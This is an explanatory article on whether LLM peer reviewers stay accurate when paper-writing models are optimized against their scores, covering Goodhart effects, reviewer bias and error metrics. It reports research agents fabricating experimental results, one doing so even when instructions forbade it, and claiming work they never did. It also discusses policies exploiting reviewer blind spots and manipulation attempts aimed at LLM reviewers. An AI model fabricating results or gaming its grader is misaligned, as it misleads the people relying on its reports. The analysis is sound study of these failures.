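# Whether LLM reviewers validated on human-written papers stay accurate on papers optimized against them

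## What does it mean for a reviewer's agreement to transfer?

Peer review is how scientific journals and conferences decide which papers to publish. A few researchers from the field read a submission, write comments on it and, at most machine learning conferences, give it a numerical score. An LLM reviewer is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that reads a paper and produces a written review and a score. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2026) dates the first credible machine reviews of whole manuscripts to around 2023. Some LLM reviewers are general-purpose models given only a prompt. Others are trained further on real reviews (79,000 of them for OpenReviewer) or split the work among several copies of a model with different roles.

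Developers usually evaluate an LLM reviewer by running it on papers that a conference has already judged and measuring how closely its scores or accept-and-reject decisions match the human ones. That closeness is the reviewer's agreement, and it always belongs to a particular set of papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) is a typical case. It trained a reviewer to match the average human score on 4,011 submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), then tested it on 1,000 submissions to the 2026 conference. Agreement transfers when it holds on a second set of papers from a different source. Testing on the next year's submissions checks transfer across one year, but it doesn't show whether agreement holds on papers written by a machine, particularly one trained to get high scores from that same reviewer.

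### Training a model on a reviewer's score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial, error and reward. The system's policy determines how probable each possible action is in a given situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials its policy shifts towards the actions that brought reward. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the model's entire reply, and the reward is a single number for that reply.

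Now suppose the prompt is a research topic and the text is a paper. The model drafts four papers on the topic, and an LLM reviewer scores them 4, 5, 5 and 6. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write like the draft that scored 6 and less likely to write like the one that scored 4. This repeats over thousands of topics. The model that writes the papers is called the policy, and the reviewer's score is the reward. Whether a paper is correct, new or worth reading affects the training only through the score. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a paper-writing policy in roughly this way. Best-of-n selection takes less compute. It leaves the model unchanged, generates n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

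Having human experts supply the score is impractical because training requires so many gradings. Weng and colleagues had 4,152 topics and sampled three drafts for each, so one full pass means 12,456 papers to grade. ICLR 2026, one of the largest conferences in the field, handled 19,525 valid submissions with 76,139 reviews, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One pass of training would therefore need almost two thirds of that conference's reviewing effort. Conferences are already short of reviewers, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes the shortage worsening as the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) passed 21,000 papers in 2025. Training would also have to wait for the reviews to come in. The standard way to keep a reward accurate when training language models is to collect fresh human feedback at intervals, and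 Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, call even that costly and slow. An LLM reviewer is the obvious substitute because it can grade every draft on demand.

### From agreement to reward

Anyone who uses an LLM reviewer as a reward relies on an inference, whether or not they spell it out:

1. On human-written papers, the reviewer's scores agree with those of human reviewers.
2. So its scores measure the quality of human-written papers.
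3. So its scores measure the quality of generated papers.
4. So training a policy to raise its scores raises the quality of the papers.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tests its Automated Reviewer on human-written papers, then uses it to judge the quality of generated papers when comparing versions of The AI Scientist, a paper-generating system.

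The usual validation study measures agreement only on human-written papers. Each further inference, such as that the reviewer stays accurate on papers optimized against it, needs its own evidence.

An LLM reviewer can agree with human reviewers without judging a paper's quality well. Human reviewers often disagree with one another, so even qualified reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of how good a paper is, and an LLM could match them partly by repeating human mistakes. It could also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary chatbot replies, in which someone writes that their presentation went terribly. An LLM judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but the reason it gives is that the kinder reply has a bulleted list and is easier to scan. The paper calls this spurious correctness. It does no harm as long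 as the kinder reply is also the one with the bulleted list.

An LLM reviewer that agrees with experts on human-written papers might not agree with them on generated papers. A difference between the papers developers validated a reviewer on and the papers they use it on is called a distribution shift. The only direct way to find out whether agreement holds after such a shift is to have experts score generated papers too and compare their scores with the reviewer's.

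Even if the reviewer passes that test, raising its scores may not raise quality. Holding a lit match under an accurate thermostat sensor raises the reading without warming the room. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies this to peer review, where the aim (good science) is hard to observe and the proxy (a score) is easy to observe. A Goodhart divergence occurs when reviewer scores keep rising under training while expert scores rise less, stall or fall. Detecting one requires expert scores on the policy's papers from before and after the optimization.

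### Three kinds of paper

Evidence on this question comes from three kinds of paper, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The usual validation studies use human-written papers. Unoptimized model-written papers come from a language model that was not trained or selected for a reviewer's approval. Policy-generated papers come from a policy that was trained to raise a reviewer's score, or whose drafts were selected to raise it.

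There is some evidence on whether LLM reviewers' scores measure the quality of generated papers that, for the most part, nobody had optimized against those reviewers. The organizers of Agents4Science, a conference for papers by AI authors, tuned the instructions of three LLM reviewers until their scores correlated well with human scores on ICLR papers, then used them on the conference's submissions. Human experts also scored 79 of these submissions, as *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports. The organizers did catch two submissions containing attempts to manipulate the LLM reviewers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers scored model-written papers above human-written ones in pairs where human annotators more often preferred the human-written paper.

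Good agreement on unoptimized papers does not establish that a reviewer will be accurate on optimized ones, because a validation study averages over all the reviewer's errors, while optimization selects those that favour the paper. Suppose an LLM reviewer scores every draft correctly, except that one in a hundred contains some pattern, such as a certain way of presenting results, that adds four undeserved points. The average error is 0.04 points, too small to notice, and a study of 79 papers would have a 45 per cent chance of including no such draft. If someone then generates a hundred drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one contains the pattern, and with four extra points it will usually win. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it makes the pattern itself more common. If training continues until nearly every draft contains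 it, the average error approaches four points, even though the reviewer is the same one that passed validation.

Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment by Lai and colleagues, though with general-purpose replies rather than research papers. They trained the same small language model on the verdicts of each of two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose agreement with preference labels differed by less than one percentage point on each of three standard benchmarks (74.1 against 74.7 per cent on one of them). The reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general tasks, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B had the higher rate of spurious correctness, with 59 per cent of its correct verdicts on the benchmark cited above resting on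 unsound reasons, against 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Near-equal agreement before training can therefore be followed by opposite results, though two judges are too few to prove that spurious correctness was the cause.

Agreement also depends on which outputs it is measured on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that during training a reward model (any model whose score serves as the reward) scores only the current policy's outputs, so agreement measured on other outputs may be misleading. The policy also keeps changing as it is trained. Optimization pressure is how far selection or training has moved the papers towards high scores. Researchers often express it as a KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained policy's probabilities differ from those it started with. Papers chosen as the better of two drafts barely differ from unoptimized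 ones, but papers from the end of a long training run may differ greatly, so agreement that holds at low pressure has to be checked again at high pressure.

### Level, ranking and the top scores

A reviewer can disagree with experts in several ways, some of which matter much more for training than others. A level error means that scores for a set of papers are too high or too low on average. A ranking error means that the scores put papers in a different order from the expert scores. Ranking errors among the papers with the highest reviewer scores should be considered separately.

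Here are five invented papers on one topic, with their expert scores and the scores of three invented LLM reviewers.

| Paper | Expert score | Lenient reviewer | Reviewer wrong at the bottom | Reviewer wrong at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

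The lenient reviewer is two points too generous to every paper and gets the order exactly right. If the question is whether these papers deserve acceptance at a threshold of 6, it is a bad guide, since it passes four papers where the experts would pass two. As a reward it is perfect. Lambert describes a widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the signal for each output is its score minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtract the average from the lenient scores and the result runs from −2 to +2 in steps of one, just as it does for the expert scores. The leniency has vanished. (It vanishes only because it is the same for every draft. A reviewer that is generous to polished drafts and strict with plain ones has a ranking error, and subtracting an average won't remove it.)

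The ranking therefore determines which way the policy moves. Accordingly, Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs it orders correctly. They also prove that accuracy alone does not guarantee fast learning. A reviewer that gave the five papers 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 would rank them perfectly, but the policy could improve extremely slowly because the scores are so close together on the reward scale.

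The remaining two reviewers look equally good by any overall measure. Both have the right average score, order nine of the ten pairs correctly, and have a correlation of 0.9 with the expert scores. One swaps the two worst papers, so with best-of-five selection it still picks paper E, the best of the set. The other swaps the two best, so it picks D.

Reinforcement learning has the same bias towards the top. The policy is usually trained to maximize its reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues start from a known result that the best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the five papers are equally likely at the start and β is 0.5. Each extra point from the reviewer then multiplies a paper's probability by about 7.4 before rescaling.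 The average expert score is 5 before training. After training, it is 6.84 under the lenient reviewer. It is also 6.84 under the reviewer wrong at the bottom, because the trained policy hardly ever writes papers like A and B. Under the reviewer wrong at the top, it is 6.10.

Zhang and colleagues worked out the same effect for a continuous range of quality. When the reward reverses the order of the best outputs, results look acceptable while the policy stays near its starting point and collapse as it moves away. The policy still comes close to the optimum at moderate distances from that point if the reward ranks only the best tenth correctly and misgrades the rest. These calculations assume an ideal optimizer, which real training only approximates. But the exponential weighting comes from the training objective and does not depend on the kind of text, so it also applies to a policy that writes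 papers under this objective.

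## How well do LLM reviewers agree with humans on human-written papers?

An LLM reviewer's agreement with humans is hard to interpret without knowing how well humans agree with each other. To measure this, the NeurIPS organizers picked about a tenth of the 2021 submissions at random and sent each one to two committees with different reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision). Yamada and colleagues use the results as the human baseline for their Automated Reviewer, treating one committee's decisions as correct and grading the other committee against them.

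| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 462 | 558 |

The committees agreed on 561 of the 764 papers, an accuracy of 73 per cent. A committee that rejected every paper would have agreed with the first committee on 558, also 73 per cent, so accuracy is a poor measure when most papers are rejected.

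Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the success rates on papers that should be accepted and papers that should be rejected, so rejecting everything scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The second committee accepted 48 per cent of the first group and rejected 83 per cent of the second, which averages to about 0.65. (Yamada and colleagues report 0.66 because they randomly drop papers from the second group until the two are the same size.)

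Balanced accuracy does not show whether a reviewer is too strict or too lenient. The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer accepts, here 96 of 558, or 17 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it rejects, here 107 of 206, or 52 per cent. A reviewer with these two rates swapped would have the same balanced accuracy, but it would be lenient rather than strict.

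Other measures use scores instead of verdicts. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. Because it averages over all pairs, it is a poor measure of how well a reviewer orders the very best papers. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Both AUC and correlation ignore leniency, since adding two points to every score changes neither. Mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between a reviewer's score and the human one, penalizes leniency, but a reviewer can do well on it without telling good papers from bad.

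### The Automated Reviewer

Yamada and colleagues built their reviewer on OpenAI's o4-mini. It reads the text of a paper and fills in a review form based on the NeurIPS guidelines, with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a verdict. It does this five times with the same prompt, then acts as an area chair, reading the five reviews and writing a meta-review with the final decision.

The test compared these decisions with ICLR's own. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and o4-mini's training data might have included both the papers and their acceptance decisions. A second set came from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

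| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Rejecting every 2017–2024 paper | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The Automated Reviewer has about the same balanced accuracy as a second committee. Its drop from 0.69 to 0.66 on papers from after the training cutoff is within the margins of error, so memorized decisions probably explain little of its success.

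The human figures in this comparison come from a different conference, a weakness that Yamada and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for F1, another of their headline results, which combines precision (the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance) with recall (the share of deserving papers that the reviewer accepted). The Automated Reviewer gets 0.62 on the older papers and 0.67 on the 2025 papers, against 0.49 for the human committee. But F1 rises with the share of good papers in the set. The conference had accepted 44 per cent of the 2025 papers, so a reviewer that accepted everything would get 0.61 on them, compared with 0.42 on the NeurIPS papers used for the human committee. The Automated Reviewer beats this baseline by 0.06 on the 2025 papers and the human committee beats it by 0.07, so the Automated Reviewer's lead on those papers disappears.

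The human committee erred mostly by rejecting papers that the other committee wanted, while the Automated Reviewer errs mostly by accepting papers that ICLR rejected. Its false positive rate is about three times the human rate. That gap is well outside the 0.10 margin of error, although the paper's supplement describes the two rates as comparable. The published rates imply that the Automated Reviewer accepted roughly 58 per cent of the older papers, compared with ICLR's 35 per cent, and about two thirds of the 2025 papers.

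### Why false positives matter to a policy

A reviewer's false positives harm a policy in training more than its false negatives do. If the reviewer rejects a good paper, the policy misses that reward but can still get one for other good papers. Accepting a bad paper rewards the policy for bad work, which is usually easier to produce.

The policy also gets many attempts. Suppose it writes four drafts that all deserve rejection, and the reviewer's errors on them are independent. The chance that the reviewer accepts at least one is 53 per cent at the human false positive rate of 0.17, and 95 per cent at a rate of 0.52. These numbers are only a rough guide, because drafts by one model on one topic resemble each other, so the errors won't be independent. The resemblance offers little protection, though, because a reviewer that accepts one bad draft will probably accept similar ones, and training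 makes such drafts more common.

Some of the high false positive rate comes from leniency, which is easy to change. In a separate comparison of prompts, Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject when unsure. The false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18, but the false negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41, so balanced accuracy barely changed. The choice of model made an even bigger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74 per cent of the papers that humans had rejected. GPT-4o accepted only 3 per cent of them, but it also rejected 88 per cent of the papers that humans had accepted.

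A stricter prompt would help someone judge whether a generated paper deserves acceptance. It may do little for training with GRPO, where a uniform drop in scores cancels out. The false positives that matter in training are bad papers that outscore good ones.

AUC should measure how often a reviewer scores an accepted paper above a rejected one. The paper reports AUCs of 0.69 and 0.65 for the Automated Reviewer and 0.65 for the human committee. Each value equals, to within rounding, the average of the reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers. AUC always equals this average when a reviewer's only output is accept or reject, so these AUCs probably come from the verdicts and not from the scores of 1 to 10, in which case they add nothing to balanced accuracy. How well the scores order papers remains unknown, and a policy trained on the scores depends on that order.

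### CycleReviewer and the trouble with average error

Weng and colleagues validated the scores of CycleReviewer, which supplied the reward for their paper-writing policy, CycleResearcher. They built CycleReviewer by further training a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model on the reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 submissions, and tested it on 782 others. For each paper, it simulates several reviewers in order from harshest to most generous and averages their scores.

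Nobody knows a paper's true score, so Weng and colleagues set aside one human reviewer and use the average of the other reviewers' scores as a proxy. A single human reviewer's score differs from that average by 1.16 points on a scale of 1 to 10. CycleReviewer's score differs by 0.92 points, about 21 per cent less. (The abstract gives 26.89 per cent, which does not match the paper's results table.) Humans are slightly more accurate on accept-or-reject decisions, at 75.40 per cent against 74.24 per cent for CycleReviewer.

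CycleReviewer beats a human reviewer on MAE but not on decisions. This may be partly because MAE favors cautious scores near the average. Suppose four papers deserve 4, 5, 6 and 7. A reviewer who gives them 2.5, 3.5, 7.5 and 8.5 ranks them perfectly but has an MAE of 1.5. A reviewer who gives every paper 5.5 has an MAE of only 1, but would be useless as a reward because a policy can't learn from a score that never changes.

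How noisy do human reviewers have to be before this strategy beats them? Suppose each human score is the paper's quality plus a random error. Let V be the variance of quality across papers and E the variance of the error. Against the average of m other reviewers:

- A human reviewer has an expected squared error of E + E/m.
- A scorer that gives every paper the overall average has an expected squared error of V + E/m.

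On squared error, the constant scorer wins whenever V is smaller than E, which is when the correlation between two human reviewers, V/(V + E), is below 0.5. Absolute error behaves similarly. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) found a correlation of 0.18 across more than 112,000 pairs of human scores at ICLR 2026. Reviewers gave those scores before the authors replied and before conferring with each other. Replies and discussion tend to bring scores together, so the correlation between final scores was probably higher.

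The general-purpose models that Weng and colleagues tested also show that MAE is a poor measure of how well a model judges papers. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an MAE of 1.34, not far from the human 1.16, but its decisions were right only 51 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had almost the same decision accuracy (53.06 and 52.58 per cent), and their other results are consistent with giving nearly every paper the same verdict. But GPT-4o-mini had a much better MAE, 1.53 against 2.24, presumably because its scores were closer to the middle.

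CycleReviewer cannot be giving every paper the same score, because that would not get 74 per cent of decisions right on a set this evenly split. But its score is an average over several simulated reviewers, which pulls it towards the middle, while the human score it is compared with comes from a single reviewer. Some of its lead on MAE probably comes from this averaging. Its training and test papers also came from the same year of the same conference, which makes this a very easy test of transfer.

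### AI reviews at ICLR 2026

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to write their reviews with an LLM. A commercial detector classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues used these labels to test whether scores from the AI-generated reviews or from the other reviews better predict whether a paper is accepted. They also checked the labels against complaints from authors, and found that the detector had flagged 50 of the 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-written.

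On the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI-generated review, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average score from AI-generated reviews. Baumann and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI-generated reviews are less informative.

The gap is hard to interpret, though, because both kinds of review went to the area chairs who made the decisions. Scores that feed into a decision will predict it even if they contain no insight. Most papers also had more human reviews than AI ones, so the human average was less noisy and probably carried more weight. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the human AUC fell to 0.798 and the AI AUC rose to 0.751, which closed more than half of the gap. Some of the rest could come from area chairs recognizing AI-written reviews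 and discounting them. A person also submitted each of these reviews, possibly after choosing the score themselves, so even 0.751 can't be read as the accuracy of an LLM working alone.

A smaller experiment avoids the problem. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, and these reviews had no influence on the outcome. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers. Measuring only the correlation between LLM and human scores would miss this large overestimate.

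| Pair of reviewers | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|
| Two humans, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 |
| Two humans, the 60 papers | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| Claude and a human | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude | 0.49 |

The agreement between AI and human scores is weak, as Baumann and colleagues say, but so is the agreement between humans, and GPT-5.1 agreed with a human reviewer slightly better than another human did. Noise in the human scores also limits how high the correlation could go. If two reviewers correlate at 0.18, then under the simple model used above, even a perfect judge of quality would correlate with either of them at only the square root of 0.18, about 0.42. Compared with that limit, 0.26 isn't bad. All of these numbers are uncertain, though, because the sample is only 60 papers.

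The correlation of 0.49 between the two models is more worrying. If the models agreed only because both respond to the quality that human reviewers also respond to, their correlation would be about 0.2, based on the other figures in the table. The models apparently share some further preference that the humans don't. This preference might be a bias, or it might reflect a real merit that human reviewers overlook.

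The two models' written reviews are also more alike than human reviews are. Baumann and colleagues turned each review into a vector of numbers that represents its content and wording, and measured how close the vectors were. Two human reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.811, and the two models' reviews had 0.882. For the weaknesses and questions sections alone, the gap was wider, with 0.658 for humans and 0.835 for the models. The models also repeated themselves from one paper to the next. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while no phrase of that length appeared in more than 1 per cent of the reviews submitted to ICLR. Both models worked from the same prompt, which must explain some of the similarity. But among the reviews submitted to ICLR, the AI-generated ones, presumably written with many different prompts, were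 also more alike than the rest, though by a smaller margin.

Averaging reviews from several LLM reviewers cancels mistakes that differ between them, but not mistakes they share. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews come from one model with one prompt, so averaging them can smooth out randomness in the model's answers but not a preference that appears in all five. A policy that finds such a preference can use it to influence the whole panel.

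### Judging the criticisms instead of the verdict

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that matching verdicts is a weak test, because two reviewers can give a paper the same score for completely different reasons. They also point out that the human verdict is close to arbitrary for many papers. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee rejected 50.6 per cent of the papers that the other accepted, and the figure in a similar 2014 experiment was 49.5 per cent.

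Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. For each one, the scientists judged whether it was correct and clearly stated, then whether it mattered, then whether the reviewer had backed it up.

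On average, 60.0 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, against 48.2 per cent for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. Claude and Gemini roughly matched the best-rated human, and all three models beat the worst-rated one. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human because its criticisms were more often important, though about one in seven was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen for the human. Claude faulted one air-pollution paper for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in detail and gave the equation. But the models often checked the authors' code against the text, which one of the scientists admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long.

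The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider this a handicap for the models, but it may also have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms has a reason to leave out minor ones. The human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms each, and minor ones, such as remarks about typos, lower the share that counts as significant.

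Kim and colleagues also found overlap among the models. When they paired criticisms of the same paper by two different models, about 21 per cent of the pairs made the same point about the same thing, compared with about 3 per cent for two humans. Three models together commented on 83 per cent of the things that human reviewers had picked out, but made only 46 per cent of the humans' criticisms.

These results are good news for anyone who wants comments on a draft. They carry over less easily to training, because the study assessed the reviewers' criticisms, not their scores. A reviewer could list five real flaws and still give the paper an 8, and in the kind of training described so far, the policy would be trained on the 8. The models in this study also had web search, the supplementary files, and any source code the authors had supplied, while the Automated Reviewer gets only the text of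 the paper.

Kim and colleagues have since turned the study into a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which an LLM replaces the expert judges. It covers 78 papers and measures the share of each model's criticisms that pass all three tests and the share of the good human criticisms that the model also raises. GPT-5.4 gets 94 per cent on the first measure and 27 per cent on the second. Claude Opus 4.5, which has the best combined result of the twelve models, gets 75 and 38 per cent, so even it misses most of the valid problems that human reviewers found. If a reviewer's scores followed its criticisms, one that rarely raises false alarms but overlooks most flaws would score papers too high when their flaws are the kind it misses.

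### What a noisy yardstick can establish

Even a perfect reviewer would fall well short of full agreement with the NeurIPS decisions. Suppose each paper either deserves acceptance or doesn't, and the two committees are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. Their decisions have a correlation of 0.31, so each committee's correlation with the truth is the square root of that, about 0.56. A reviewer who knew the truth about every paper, and accepted about as many as the committees do, would then have a balanced accuracy of about 0.78 against one committee's decisions. The realistic range is therefore 0.5 to about 0.78, with a second human committee near the middle, at 0.66.

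The Automated Reviewer's score of 0.66 on new papers is similar to a second committee's. This rules out random verdicts and makes it unlikely that the verdicts come mainly from memory. But the calculation for a second committee assumes that the two committees make independent mistakes. That assumption may not hold for an LLM, which has learned from the same literature, and sometimes the same reviews, that shaped human reviewers' taste. It could reach 0.66 by judging quality as well as a committee does, or by judging it less well and sharing more of the committee's prejudices, and comparing its verdicts with conference decisions can't show which.

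Validation also has the least data on top scores, which are the scores papers are optimized to reach. In a test set of 1,000 papers, the top 1 per cent is ten papers, so errors on them barely change the overall agreement figures. Checking those ten separately would help only a little. If human reviewers had rejected two of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of undeserved top scores would run from about 3 to 56 per cent.

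## Why might agreement change when the papers come from a model?

An LLM reviewer's agreement with experts can change when it moves from human-written to model-written papers, even if nobody has optimized the papers against it. Sometimes the reviewer judges each paper as well as before, and agreement changes only because fewer of the papers are good or their quality varies less. In other cases its judgments get worse because it relies on patterns that hold for human authors but not for a model.

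### Fewer good papers

On the 2025 ICLR papers, the Automated Reviewer had a false negative rate of 0.17 and a false positive rate of 0.52. If it reviewed 1,000 papers at those error rates and 44 per cent were good, the share that the conference accepted, it would accept 365 of the 440 good papers and 291 of the 560 bad ones, so about 56 per cent of its acceptances would be right. If only 50 of the 1,000 papers were good, the same error rates would lead it to accept about 42 good papers and 494 bad ones, and only 8 per cent of its acceptances would be right.

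For generated papers, 5 per cent may be too high. Yamada and colleagues picked three promising manuscripts by The AI Scientist and sent them to an ICLR workshop. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, but the team thought none was good enough for the main conference. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, an experiment in which three AI agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) wrote 117 computer science papers. The researchers concluded that none reached the standard of a top venue. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6-Astra, on follow-up studies that working scientists had proposed. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, as graded by an LLM. Requiring a paper to meet every condition is harsher than ordinary peer review.

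The 8 per cent figure assumes that the reviewer's error rates stay the same on generated papers, and they may not. In the ResearchArena experiment, Zhang and colleagues also tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an LLM reviewer that reads only the manuscript. It gives scores but no verdict, so they read its reviews and decided which ones amounted to an acceptance. By that count, it accepted 76 per cent of the human-written papers that ICLR had accepted and 52 per cent of those that ICLR had rejected. It accepted 41 per cent of Claude Code's papers, 13 per cent of Codex's and 5 per cent of Kimi Code's, which comes to about 23 of the 117 generated papers. If none of the 117 deserved acceptance, all 23 acceptances were mistakes, but the false positive rate still fell from 52 to about 20 per cent, presumably because many of the generated papers were worse than a typical rejected submission and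 so easier to reject.

AUC can stay the same when good papers are scarce, because the shortage doesn't make the reviewer any worse at telling a good paper from a bad one. But bad papers then make up most of those that score above the threshold. The average level error can also grow if the reviewer is more generous to weak papers than to strong ones.

### A narrower range of quality

Conference submissions range from hopeless to excellent. Papers by a single model may be much more alike, especially if they are on the same topic, which would make them harder to rank.

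Suppose again that a score is the paper's quality plus a random error, with the same spread of error for every set of papers. The correlation between score and quality is then

√(variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)).

A correlation of 0.5 between a reviewer's scores and paper quality means that the error variance is three times the quality variance. If the spread of quality halves, its variance falls to a quarter and the correlation drops to √(0.25/3.25), or about 0.28. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the share of pairs that the reviewer puts in the right order falls from 67 to 59 per cent, even though the reviewer is no worse on any one paper. Agreement with human scores falls even more, because those are noisy too. Two equally noisy reviewers that correlate at 0.5 on the wider set correlate at only 0.2 on the narrower one.

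The reviewer therefore makes more ranking errors, with no change in level. Choosing the top-scoring draft also helps less. In this example, it improves quality just over a quarter as much as it did with the wider range, because the reviewer picks the best draft less reliably and the best draft is ahead of the others by less.

Nobody seems to have measured whether generated papers vary less in quality than human-written ones. In the ResearchArena experiment, the Stanford reviewer's scores had a standard deviation of 0.70 for human-written papers and 0.70 to 0.85 for papers from the three agents. This is weak evidence against a narrower range of quality. In the example above, most of the spread in scores comes from error, so halving the spread in quality would only reduce the standard deviation of the scores from 0.70 to 0.63. The agents' papers also covered 13 topics, while GRPO training compares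 drafts on the same topic.

### Cues that lose their meaning

No reviewer can check everything in a paper, so reviewers also rely on signs that the work was done with care. Fluent prose, tidy statistics and a full set of ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time) take human authors a lot of effort, and authors who make that effort have usually been careful elsewhere too. A language model can produce all of these easily, whether or not the research is good.

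Suppose 80 per cent of careful human-written papers and 30 per cent of careless ones have a full ablation table. If half of all papers are careful, a paper with the table has a 73 per cent chance of being careful. If a model puts the table in 95 per cent of its papers regardless of quality, that chance is only 50 per cent, the same as for any other paper. A reviewer that has learned to give an extra point for the table will give it to 95 per cent of the model's papers, whether or not they are careful.

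As long as nearly every generated paper has the cue, this is a level error. Ranking errors appear when only some generated papers have it, for reasons unrelated to quality. In the ResearchArena experiment, 64 per cent of Kimi Code's papers analysed the complexity of their algorithms, compared with 10 per cent of Codex's. Kimi Code's papers also had more equations and sometimes included theorems, which Codex's never did. But they were less trustworthy, since 77 per cent of them did not match the agent's own code or results, compared with 5 per cent of Codex's. Despite the extra mathematics, the Stanford reviewer gave Kimi Code the lowest average score.

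The LLM reviewer may have been misled by the papers' topics. It scored papers higher in fields that need graphics processors (GPUs), such as computer vision, than in fields that don't, by 0.61 points for Codex's papers and 0.20 for Kimi Code's. Reviewers who could inspect the code scored papers in the non-GPU fields higher, by 0.03 points for Codex and 0.50 for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write better-looking papers in the GPU fields, which are well established, but that the experiments there are harder to run correctly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

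### Experiments the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer that reads only the text has to assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe. This assumption is sometimes wrong for human authors, but it is often wrong for research agents. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), a coding agent made up simulated results when it could not get an experiment to run, and it kept doing so even when the instructions forbade fabrication. *LLM-REVal* deliberately had a model predict the results of experiments instead of running them. Its LLM reviewers still scored these papers above human-written ones.

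Newer agents do better but are still unreliable. Lee and colleagues checked each of their 135 agent-written papers against the agent's code and logs, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims about work the agent never did, mismatches between the paper and the code, and numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

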